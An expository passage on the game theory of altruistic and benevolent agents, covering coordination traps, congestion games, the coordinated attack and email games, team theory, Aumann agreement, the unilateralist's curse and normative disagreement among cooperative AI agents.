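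A person may also care about someone's happiness as a whole, including the part that comes from caring back. Bergstrom (1989), in *Love and Spaghetti, the Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, sets a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other and have gauges of happiness on their abdomens. In a simple model of such a couple, each one's happiness equals the spaghetti they eat plus b times the other's happiness. Solving the two equations gives Romeo a happiness of

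(his spaghetti + b × her spaghetti) / (1 − b²).

When b is below 1, he acts as if he cared about her spaghetti b times as much as his own, so the couple approach impartiality as b nears 1 but never become selfless. When b is above 1, the denominator is negative, and the only solution makes both of them happier the less they eat. The model breaks down here because each round of sympathy adds more than the one before.

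### Two students and an exam

Impartial agents do not face Heckathorn's dilemma, but Corts describes a game that can create a dilemma for them. Two students each decide whether to study for an exam. A student who does not study when the other does loses 4, as might happen if the teacher grades them relative to each other.

| | Second student studies | Second student does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First student studies** | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
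| **First student does not** | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A selfish student gets 2 by studying, whatever the other does, and −4 or 0 by not studying. So both study, which is the best outcome for both.

If each student instead cares equally about both, each maximises the average of the two payoffs. The average is 2 if both study, 0 if neither does and −1 if only one does. It is still an equilibrium for both to study, but it is now also an equilibrium for neither to study. A student who began to study alone would gain 2 but make the other lose 4, so an impartial student would not do it. The students now face a Hi-Lo game, like Whiff and Poof with their buttons. If the other studies with probability p, the expected average is 3p − 1 from studying and −p from not studying, so a student should study only if p is above 1/4.

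The selfish students do well here because they ignore a harm that would vanish once both had studied. Even students who are less than fully impartial can lose this advantage, because the second equilibrium appears as soon as a reaches 1/3, the weight at which 2 units for oneself no longer outweigh 4 units for the other.

How much of a problem this is depends on what the students expect each other to do. Two impartial students who each give even odds that the other will study will both study, since 1/2 is well above 1/4. They both hold back only if each is fairly sure that the other will. That could happen if each knows the other is considerate and infers that the other would never risk leaving a friend behind.

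### Which games are affected

Corts also classifies the symmetric games with two players and two actions. For impartial players, such a game depends on how three total payoffs compare. Let A be the action that is better if both players choose it, and B the other.

| Total when the players act differently | What impartial players may do in equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than when both do A | One does A and the other B, but they must settle who does which | The Prisoner's Dilemma with 7 for lone defection |
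| Between the totals for both doing A and both doing B | Both do A, whatever they expect | The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma; Heckathorn's dilemma |
| Lower than when both do B | Both do A, or both do B | The exam |

A bad equilibrium among impartial players does not prove that altruism lowered anyone's welfare, because selfish players might have done no better. Bergstrom describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the total payoff is lower when one player defects than when both do. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, for example, the totals are 8 for joint cooperation, 5 for a mismatch and 6 for joint defection. Impartial players who expect each other to defect will both defect and get 3 each, as selfish players would. Selfless players would get 4 each, because cooperation is dominant for them. For impartial players, this game is the same problem as the exam, with the same threshold of 1/4. The only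 difference is that in the exam, self-interest would have led the students to the better result.

If the four payoffs of a symmetric two-by-two game are drawn independently and uniformly from a fixed range, a rough calculation gives a one in sixteen chance that the game has the exam's structure, in which selfish players are certain to reach the best result and impartial players may get stuck. Real situations are not random draws, but this suggests that the structure is uncommon without being extremely rare.

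Corts also proves that the best outcome is always an equilibrium among fully impartial players, so they can miss it only by reaching the wrong equilibrium or by failing to reach one at all. The best outcome need not be an equilibrium among partly altruistic players, and Corts shows that they can do worse than selfish players even when nobody fails to coordinate.

### Altruists who invite exploitation

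In one example of such a dilemma, Sam decides whether to save or spend his money. If he spends it, Rosa then decides whether to help him.

| | Rosa's payoff | Sam's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sam saves | 10 | 6 |
| Sam spends, Rosa does not help | 10 | 1 |
| Sam spends, Rosa helps | 8 | 7 |

If both are selfish, Sam knows that Rosa won't help, so he saves, and the total is 16. If each instead puts a weight of 0.3 on the other, Rosa would help Sam if he spent his money, because she values helping at 7.7 and refusing at 7.3. Sam foresees this and values spending at 7.3 and saving at 7.2, so he spends. The total falls to 15, even though each predicted the other correctly. This happens at any weight between 1/4 and 1/3, where Rosa cares enough to rescue Sam, but he doesn't care enough to save so that she won't have to. An impartial Sam would save, because spending would gain him 1 but lose Rosa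 2.

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism often makes people exploitable in families. They add that an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation, which can leave everyone worse off. For example, Rosa might spend her savings on a house in a distant town so that she could not help Sam. Suppose the move leaves each of them worse off by 1, in Sam's case because he misses her company. Sam now saves, and Rosa ends up with 9 and Sam with 5. With a weight of 0.7 on her own payoff and 0.3 on Sam's, Rosa values this outcome at 7.8, slightly more than the 7.7 she expects if she stays. Both are worse off than two selfish people, who would have ended up with 10 and 6.

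Bernheim and Stark also argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, selfish suspects who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to answer defection with defection. If each suspect places a weight of 0.3 on the other's payoff, that threat is not credible. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.5 to the injured suspect and defecting is worth 1, so he would rather keep cooperating even though he is being exploited. He could still threaten to defect until the offender makes amends by cooperating alone, but this works only if the offender is willing to do so.

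*The Limits to Altruism* (Povey, 2014), a survey of the economics of altruism, draws a similar conclusion from a model of sequential punishment in which too much altruism is bad for society. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least, losing the threat of punishment matters only to agents who are still tempted to defect, since impartial suspects cooperate without it.

### Congestion and shared costs

Computer scientists have studied how much altruism can worsen outcomes in congestion games, where players choose among shared resources, such as roads, that become slower or more expensive as more players use them. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal.

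*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) presents exact bounds that Caragiannis and colleagues had proved for games in which costs rise linearly with use. When every player puts weight a on the total cost to the others, the price of anarchy is (5 − a)/(2 − a) for weights up to 1/2. It rises from 5/2 when players are selfish (a = 0) to 3 when they are impartial (a = 1/2). For higher weights it is (2 − a)/(1 − a), which grows without limit as the players approach selflessness. Bilò's own result is that if each player counts its friends' costs as fully as its own and ignores everyone else's, the price of anarchy can reach 17/3, well above its value when all players are selfish or all are impartial.

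Each of these numbers is a worst case over a whole family of games, and the game that is worst for selfish players may not be the one that is worst for impartial players. Milchtaich (2021) points this out in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, but also gives a single game in which altruism can do harm. It has two users and four resources, which we can picture as drivers and roads. Each driver takes either a bypass or any two of three short roads, A, B and C. The bypass takes 9 minutes plus 1 for each driver on it. Road A takes 2.5 minutes plus 1 per driver, and roads B and C each take 1 minute plus 2 per driver.

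The best plan is for one driver to take A and B and the other to take A and C. Each then drives for 7.5 minutes, a total of 15, and selfish drivers always end up with this plan. Impartial drivers may instead get stuck with one on the bypass for 10 minutes and the other on B and C for 6, a total of 16. The driver on the bypass would save 1.5 minutes by switching to A and B but would delay the other by 2, so an impartial driver doesn't switch. A selfish driver would, and the other would then save time by switching from B to A, which gives the best plan.

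The loss can be far greater when people split a fixed cost. Suppose ten friends rent a hall for $100 a month and split the rent equally, and a hall just as good across the road costs $5. A selfish friend would move even alone, to pay $5 instead of $10, and the rest would soon follow. An impartial friend would not move alone, because the others would still have to pay $100 for the first hall and the group's total rent would rise to $105. If all ten are impartial, nobody moves, however expensive the first hall is. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, prove more generally that in cost-sharing games with n players, the price of anarchy is n when all are selfish and grows without limit as they approach impartiality.

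Altruism is safer in other settings. In the simplest kind of congestion game, each player picks one resource from a list that is the same for all, as when people choose a queue. Bilò reports that the price of anarchy there falls from 4/3 among selfish players to exactly 1 among impartial ones, and returns to 4/3 only when a reaches 0.7. Milchtaich explains part of the difference by showing that more altruism never makes the equilibria worse if two conditions hold. First, players can always get from one arrangement to another by changing their choices one at a time, without the use of any resource overshooting or moving in the wrong direction. Second, each extra user adds at least as much to the total cost as the one before. The two drivers don't satisfy the first condition, because any single change of route moves the traffic on B or C in the wrong direction. Milchtaich also finds that altruism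 does no harm in very large populations where each person's effect on the rest is negligible, so the example of the two drivers is a poor guide to a city's rush hour.

How the agents became altruistic also matters. Milchtaich shows in earlier work that if players start from a stable equilibrium and gradually come to care more about each other, their total payoff cannot fall as long as the equilibrium stays stable. In the exam, students who began selfish and slowly grew kinder would keep studying, while students who were impartial from the start would have no such habit to rely on.

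### When the agents can talk

Conversation removes most of these problems for impartial agents, provided they already have a practice of honest speech. One student can tell the other, "I am going to study." The other has good reason to believe it, because a student who planned not to study would want the other not to study either, and so would gain nothing by lying. The message only has to raise the other's confidence above 1/4. In the hall example, one friend has to suggest that everyone move on the first of the month. Talking also helps agents reach the best equilibrium, which altruism can improve. In linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum among selfish players, and that this limit falls steadily to the optimum as the players become impartial.

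Someone still has to find the better plan, and the others have to act on it. *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2024) models a game in which either an authority or the players themselves publicly announce a route for each player. Each player then weighs its own actual delay against the delay it would cause the others if they were on their *announced* routes. If the announced plan is optimal and players weigh the two equally, every equilibrium is optimal. If the plan is 10% worse than the optimum, no equilibrium is more than 10% worse.

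The two drivers show why this helps. Suppose the plan assigns the driver on the bypass to A and B, and the other driver to A and C. The driver on the bypass ignores the delay he would cause on B, because the other driver is supposed to take C instead. Switching saves him 1.5 minutes and would add only 1 minute to the other driver's announced route, so he switches. The announcement lets an altruist disregard harm that others can avoid by following the plan.

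Talking helps agents much less when they are not impartial. Two selfless friends can agree to stop buying each other scotch, but at Christmas each will still want the other to have a bottle. They would need a promise they could not break, even out of kindness. Rosa can tell Sam that she will never bail him out, but Sam knows that she will if he is broke.

For impartial agents, the dilemma remains only when they cannot reach each other in time, when they are too many to agree on a plan, or when none of them has noticed that a better plan exists. The bounds for congestion games do not show how often this happens, because they describe the worst possible game, not a typical one.

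## Agents who share values but not information

Impartial agents who already have a practice of honest speech can solve most of the coordination problems above by talking. The economist Theodore Groves notes that people in an organisation who are guided by one common goal have no incentive problem.

So the natural advice to benevolent agents is to talk, but messages can get lost, talking takes time, and honest people can still disagree after hearing each other out. Lost messages are the most famous of these problems, though probably the least serious for impartial agents.

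### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two generals of the same army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at once they win, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

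General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A can't safely attack. B therefore sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and he knows that A was waiting for it, so he now needs a confirmation of his confirmation, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough to guarantee a coordinated attack. Suppose some procedure ensures that the generals attack together or not at all, and consider the joint attack with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must be delivered, because otherwise B would know nothing of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it were lost. Since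 the generals never attack separately, the other general must then attack too. This would be a joint attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the original attack had the fewest.

Each delivered message adds one more level of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many. According to *Common Knowledge Revisited*, any correct procedure for this problem therefore guarantees that neither general ever attacks, even when every message arrives. If the generals could meet and agree aloud, each would see the other hear the plan, and the problem would disappear.

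### How sure do they need to be?

The generals are stuck because they insist on certainty. Impartial agents maximise the expected total, so they have no reason to be so strict.

Suppose victory is worth 10 to the army, a lone attack is worth −20, and each messenger has a 10% chance of capture. A sends one messenger and attacks at dawn regardless, and B attacks if the messenger arrives. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 0 if they wait for certainty. If A sends three messengers by separate routes, the chance that all three are captured is 1 in 1,000, and the expected value rises to 9.97. Confirmations are still useful, because A can stop sending messengers once he receives one, but his attack no longer depends on them.

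This works so well because the losses are independent. An enemy who chooses which messengers to stop is harder to deal with. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, analyse a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch for this case, in which the agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R. It works as follows for two generals who both want to attack:

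1. One general secretly draws a whole number from 1 to R and includes it in his messages.
2. Each general keeps track of his level. He starts at 0, reaches 1 when he hears from the other, reaches 2 when he learns that the other has reached 1, and so on.
3. After R rounds, a general attacks if he knows the secret number and his level is at least that high.

The two levels never differ by more than 1, so the generals can act differently only if the secret number equals the higher level. If the enemy can't read the messages, the probability of this is at most 1/R, or 1% with 100 rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that if a method must lead to an attack whenever both generals want one and every message arrives, it can't guarantee a lower risk under the worst pattern of lost messages.

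Many joint tasks also require less precise timing than a dawn attack. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that are enough when agents only need to act within some period of each other, or to act eventually. For example, two friends meeting at a café can wait an hour for each other.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) added payoffs to the problem. Its result seems more troubling at first, because the players don't demand certainty and still fail to coordinate.

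Two players each choose whether to stay or go. On ordinary days, which are more common, it is best for both to stay. On special days it is best for both to go, but going alone is costly. With illustrative numbers, these are the payoffs on a special day:

| | Second player goes | Second player stays |
|---|---|---|
| **First player goes** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **First player stays** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

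On an ordinary day, each player gets 2 if both stay and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that player again loses 3 and the other gets 0.

Only the first player learns what kind of day it is. On a special day, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which replies, and the exchange continues until a message fails to arrive. If each message has a 1% chance of failing, about a hundred get through on average. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and then chooses.

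Suppose that both players are selfish and that the first player stays on ordinary days. If the second player has received nothing, it is almost certainly an ordinary day, so he stays. If the first player knows that it is a special day but has had no reply, either her message failed, with probability 50.25%, or his reply did. Going would bring her at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3, or about −0.5, so she stays. A second player who has received one message and no answer to his reply faces the same odds, so he stays too. The same argument applies at every later step, so neither player ever goes, even after a hundred messages. *Faulty Communication* shows that this result still holds with more realistic timing of messages and in some versions with more than two players.

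Impartial players can avoid this. On a special day, their total payoff is 4 if both go, −3 if one goes and 0 if both stay. Suppose the second player goes whenever he has received a message. If the first player gets no reply, she expects about 0.5 from going (0.4975 × 4 − 0.5025 × 3) and about −1.5 from staying, because he might go alone, so she goes. If both follow this plan, they fail to match on only 1% of special days, when the first message doesn't arrive.

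A selfish player can always avoid a loss by staying at home, but an impartial player also counts the loss to a partner who goes alone, which is enough to stop the unravelling here. Both players always staying is still an equilibrium, because going is pointless if the other never goes. Impartial players therefore still have the same problem as Whiff and Poof, which a prior agreement would normally solve.

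Rubinstein's game is also a poor argument against communication in general, because the automatic replies cause much of the coordination failure. If the computer sent one message with no replies, even a selfish first player could be 99% sure that the message had arrived, and she would go if she expected the other player to act on it. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) shows that a mediator who informs both players in the same way can also restore coordination, as long as messages rarely fail.

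### Acting on part of the evidence

Agents often must act before they can tell each other everything they have seen. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such groups, which they called teams. The members of a team share one objective but act on different information. The task is to choose in advance a rule for each member that assigns an action to each thing they might observe.

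Suppose two doctors, one at a north clinic and one at a south clinic, share a rescue helicopter. Each has one patient, with an independent 40% chance of being urgent, and knows only her own patient's condition. Flying an urgent patient to hospital is worth 10, and flying a non-urgent patient is worth 4. If both doctors call, the crew loses so much time sorting out the requests that neither patient benefits.

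| Rule | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Each doctor calls only if her own patient is urgent | 4.8 |
| The north doctor always calls and the south doctor never does | 6.4 |
| The north doctor says whether her patient is urgent, and calls if so; otherwise the south doctor calls | 7.84 |

Checking all sixteen pairs of rules shows that, without a message, the team does best if the south doctor ignores her own patient completely. The first rule seems the most sensible, and neither doctor can improve on it alone. For each doctor, calling is worth 6 if her patient is urgent and 2.4 if not, while not calling is worth 4 either way.

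Team theorists call a set of rules "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve it alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the team. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) reports that in many teams such a set is also the best for the whole team. The main condition is that the team's loss function is convex, which roughly means that a compromise between two plans is never worse than the average of the two. The helicopter case doesn't meet this condition, because each doctor either calls or doesn't, and mixing two good plans can result in two calls at once.

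The message gains the doctors 1.44, and a single doctor who saw both patients could do no better. If waiting for the message would lose them more than 1.44, they should act without it. According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), Marschak and Radner also studied this trade-off, asking how much information a team should gather when fuller information takes longer to obtain.

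### The difficulty of planning for a team

Sixteen pairs of rules are easy to check, but the number of pairs grows very quickly when agents act more than once. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions on each of five days, and sees one of two signals between one day and the next. A full plan must specify an action for every sequence of signals, so the agent has 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. Two such agents have more than four billion billion pairs of plans.

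A faster method than checking every joint plan might exist, but there are limits to how fast it can be. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues study agents who share one reward, act over a fixed number of steps and each see only part of the situation. They prove that finding the best joint plan for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

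A single agent with a partial view has an easier problem, though still a hard one. It is in the class PSPACE, which theorists believe is smaller than the class for two agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the difference to two agents' lack of a common belief state. A single agent can summarize everything it has seen as probabilities over possible current states, and plan from those. Two agents with different histories have no shared summary, and the best action for each depends on what the other may have seen.

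If every agent could see every observation, the team could plan as one agent. But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, find that adding communication doesn't lower the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they study. Both can be true if messages are limited or carry a penalty, since the agents must then also plan what to send and when. Goldman and Zilberstein also identify easier classes, including some goal-directed problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

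These are all worst-case results about finding the best plan, so a team that needs only a good plan may find one much more easily.

### Can well-meaning agents agree to disagree?

Suppose now that the agents have plenty of time and a reliable channel. There is a famous argument that they should end up with the same beliefs. An agent's prior is its probability for an event before it sees its evidence, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and never describe it to each other.

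Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gives an example, restated here with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Ann and Bo how likely it is to be 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Bo learns only whether it is card 4. They both know who learns what.

The card is 1. Ann knows it is 1 or 2, so her answer is 1/2. Bo knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Ann can work out Bo's answer because she knows the card isn't 4. Bo can work out Ann's because she would say 1/2 whichever pair she had. So they disagree even though each knows the other's answer. But Bo doesn't know that Ann knows his answer, because as far as he knows the card might be 3, and then she couldn't tell whether his answer was 1/3 or 1.

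If Bo now says "1/3" aloud, Ann learns nothing new and repeats "1/2". If the card had been 3, she would have learned from Bo's answer that it wasn't 4, and she would have changed her answer to 0. Bo therefore infers that the card is 1 or 2 and changes his answer to 1/2, so they now agree.

Conversations like this can be short. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson shows that two agents with a common prior can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other after on the order of 1/ε² messages, however much each of them knows. Such agents would not talk much like people. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. When Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, rather than to a figure between the two.

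Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, and Ann sees one and Bo sees the other. When asked how likely the coins are to match, both say 1/2. They agree at once and learn nothing, though they would know whether the coins match if each said which side they saw. Aaronson's result leaves open the question of when agreed estimates are approximately correct, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. The benefit of this kind of agreement can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication. Benevolent agents should therefore share their evidence when they can, as well as their conclusions.

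Aumann's conditions can fail even when everyone means well. The common prior is the most doubtful of them, because benevolence does not determine what an agent believes before seeing the evidence. Suppose two doctors read the same trial, whose results are four times as likely if a drug is safe as if it is not. The first started at 50% and is now 80% confident that the drug is safe, while the second started at 10% and is now at 31%. They have no more evidence to exchange, but only the first would prescribe the drug.

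The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people given exactly the same information would never differ like this. Aaronson argues that if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their schooling or genes, and it is hard to see why either should favour the prior they happened to get. This is a good reason for each doctor to be less sure of herself, but it doesn't determine which prior they should share.

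Aumann thought his theorem might be evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He added that they may suspect each other of systematic bias, and the theorem requires each to trust that the other has reasoned correctly. Common knowledge of the estimates is less of an obstacle. People who trust each other have it once they share their estimates face to face, and a reliable channel is close enough for most purposes.

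### The unilateralist's curse

A difference of opinion does little harm while the agents are only talking, but it matters much more when any one of them can act alone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released a dozen or two European rabbits there, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits spread across the country and did enormous damage.

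Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that we should expect this kind of mistake even when all the agents care only about the common good. If each agent acts on its own estimate of an action's value, the one with the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Bidders in an auction have the same problem, since the winner is often the one who most overvalued the item.

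A group can be biased in favour of acting even when none of its members is. Suppose an action is worth −1 to the world, and each agent's estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts if its estimate is above 0, which requires an error of more than 1. One agent alone makes that mistake 16% of the time. If five agents make independent estimates, the chance that none of them makes it is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time. With twenty agents, the figure is 97%.

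If the five agree to act only when at least three of them are in favour, the chance of a mistake falls to about 3%. They could do slightly better by averaging their estimates, because the average reflects how strongly each agent is for or against acting. Even letting one agent, chosen for an irrelevant trait like height, decide for all of them brings the risk back down to 16%.

Voting helps because the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If they read the same reports or learned from the same teachers, their errors will be correlated. A calculation with the same numbers shows the effect:

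| Who decides | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who wants to act | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| One agent chosen in advance | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Three-of-five vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting a less effective remedy. If all five agents make identical errors, a vote is no better than asking one of them. With a shared bias, a vote can be worse than asking one agent. If every estimate is too high by 1.5 on average, a single agent wrongly favours the action 69% of the time, and a vote of five agents with otherwise independent errors approves it 83% of the time. This happens because, when each voter is more likely than not to hold a view, a majority is even more likely to hold it, whether or not it is correct.

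Agents who can't communicate have another remedy. Before acting, each can ask what the action is probably worth, assuming its own estimate is the highest in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the resulting thresholds for actions whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, with errors of the same size as before. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1. Each agent must know roughly how many others there are, how reliable they are, and that they are following the same policy. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage such calculations, which is one reason they also propose simple rules such as voting.

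The curse also applies to vetoes. If an action is worth +1 and any one of five agents can veto it, at least one wrongly does so 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some UN Security Council vetoes may come from such differences of judgment, though others clearly reflect national interests.

### When should an agent not defer?

A vote also blocks some good actions. If the action were worth +1, a vote would reject it 3% of the time, whereas if anyone could take it, at least one of the five would almost certainly do so. If every proposal is worth either +1 or −1 and errors are independent, letting anyone act is better than voting only when more than about 95% of proposals are good. That threshold is high, but some everyday kinds of initiative may well meet it, and waiting for a vote has its own drawbacks.

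Bostrom and colleagues consider the harder case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. One reply is that the imagined vote should have included some of the many people outside the government whom the war affected. A vote among those able to act can be misleading in other cases too. People who judged an action harmful may never have acquired the means to take it, leaving a disproportionate number of voters who favor it.

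The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises a more general concession by Bostrom and colleagues, that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. Dissidents and inventors often did great good against the wishes of almost everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. The second answer seems right, but it limits the principle, because asking well-meaning dissenters to defer even more would worsen the decisions of a group that already punishes dissent.

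An agent also has good reason not to defer when it holds decisive evidence that the others lack. Suppose an engineer has inspected a bridge and found a crack, while four colleagues are judging by how it looks from the road. She should show them the crack before any vote. If there is no time for that, she should close the bridge, because she would learn almost nothing from their votes. Austin, by contrast, was confident about the rabbits without having any evidence that others lacked.

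## Agents who disagree about what is good

Sharing evidence can settle a dispute about facts, but some disputes remain after all the facts are shared. Suppose Ada and Mo run a small clinic with two patients and want nothing for themselves. They can follow plan A or plan B, and they agree on how much each plan would benefit each patient. Each of them supplies half of what either plan needs, so if they follow different plans, neither patient benefits. Ada judges outcomes by the sum of the patients' well-being, and Mo judges them by the product.

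| | First patient | Second patient | Ada's value (sum) | Mo's value (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both follow plan A** | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| **Both follow plan B** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| **They follow different plans** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ada prefers plan A. Mo, who multiplies the numbers, prefers plan B because a product is low when one of the numbers is small. Both would rather follow the other's plan than have the patients get nothing. Ann and Bo were in the same position before they became impartial, but Ada and Mo already care only about the patients, so more benevolence won't help them.

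Suppose Ada and Mo can't talk, and each assumes the other is equally likely to follow either plan. Ada then values following plan A at 6 and plan B at 5, while Mo values plan A at 10 and plan B at 12.5. This assumption makes things worse, because each follows their own favourite and the patients get nothing. The same reasoning led Whiff and Poof to the best result, but they had identical payoffs.

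Talking helps less here than among agents with a single goal. Ada has a reason to tell Mo that she has already ordered the supplies for plan A, even if she hasn't, because Mo would then go along with that plan. Mo has the same reason to bluff about plan B. Both may be too honest to bluff, but their concern for the patients doesn't by itself keep them honest.

It is also hard to show that either is mistaken. Ada's ranking depends on her units. If she measured the second patient's well-being in units half the size, his numbers would double, and she would prefer plan B, by 15 to 14. Mo would prefer plan B whichever units he used, so he doesn't need to know how one patient's gains compare with the other's. But Mo would also choose benefits of 11 and 10 over benefits of 100 and 1, even though one patient would lose 89 so that the other could gain 9.

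### Normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies conflicts of this kind between agents who follow different welfare functions and argues that the difficulty depends on the game.

Two friends who only need to pick the same café have a pure coordination problem. They don't need a welfare function, because neither minds which café they choose. Ann and Bo have a bargaining problem, meaning they disagree about which of several efficient equilibria is best. Their problem is symmetric, since either evening gives one of them 2 and the other 1. If they toss a coin that both can see, each has an expected payoff of 1.5. Using any even-handed welfare function, meaning one that ignores who gets which payoff, leads to this coin toss.

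In an asymmetric bargaining problem, even-handed welfare functions can disagree. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which two players get 4 and 1 if both choose one option, 2 and 2 if both choose the other, and nothing if they fail to match. Maximising the total leads to 4 and 1, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff leads to 2 and 2. Maximising the product of expected payoffs leads to a coin toss between the two options, because the toss gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5, and either option alone gives a product of 4. Even-handed welfare functions can still exclude some outcomes. For example, none would rank payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10.

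Stastny and colleagues tested the effect of such disagreements on small programs that learn by trial and error. They trained agents separately, then paired them with strangers. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, strangers usually cooperated. In two asymmetric bargaining games, strangers with the same welfare function did slightly worse than partners who had trained together, and strangers with different welfare functions did much worse. One learning method used no explicit welfare function, but in a bargaining game its agents still settled on different outcomes in different training runs. Some agents also mistook partners with a different idea of fairness for cheats and punished them.

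Their remedy is to make agents "norm-adaptive", or able to follow more than one standard. Such an agent accepts a set of welfare functions and starts with one. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its own set, and it punishes only real defection. Pairs of these agents did nearly as well as possible and failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. But an agent willing to follow either of two welfare functions ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

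These experiments used very simple agents and games, so they are weak evidence of how often more capable systems would fail. Later work still treats the problem as open. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists different notions of fairness among the challenges for cooperation.

The agents in these experiments act for principals, such as companies, that each want more for themselves. Ada and Mo have no share of their own to protect, but they still need to match. They can also mistake a partner's disagreement for bad behavior. Flexibility is less risky for them. If Mo always gives way, the patients still get 10 and 2, which Mo values at 20 instead of 25, and Ada takes nothing from anyone. Over many decisions, though, the more stubborn agent's values would prevail, even though being stubborn is no evidence that its values are better.

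Tossing a coin is a less certain solution for benevolent agents. If Ada and Mo toss a coin between their plans, the patients' expected benefits are 7.5 and 3.5. Ada adds these to get 11, halfway between her values for the two plans. If Mo multiplies the expected benefits, he gets 26.25 and prefers the coin toss to plan B. If he instead multiplies the benefits the patients actually end up with, he has an even chance of 20 or 25, which averages 22.5 and puts the coin toss between the two plans. So agents who both multiply can still disagree about whether a fair chance makes up for an unequal result.

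Agents who accept the same principle may still disagree about how to apply it. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) models two people deciding how much to pay towards a shared good. Both accept a version of Kant's rule, under which each changes their behaviour only in the proportion they would want the other to change theirs. Suppose one has 100 and the other has 200. If they apply the rule to what they give, each gives half, which raises 150 and leaves them with 50 and 100. If they apply it to what they keep, they can raise the same 150 and keep 75 each.

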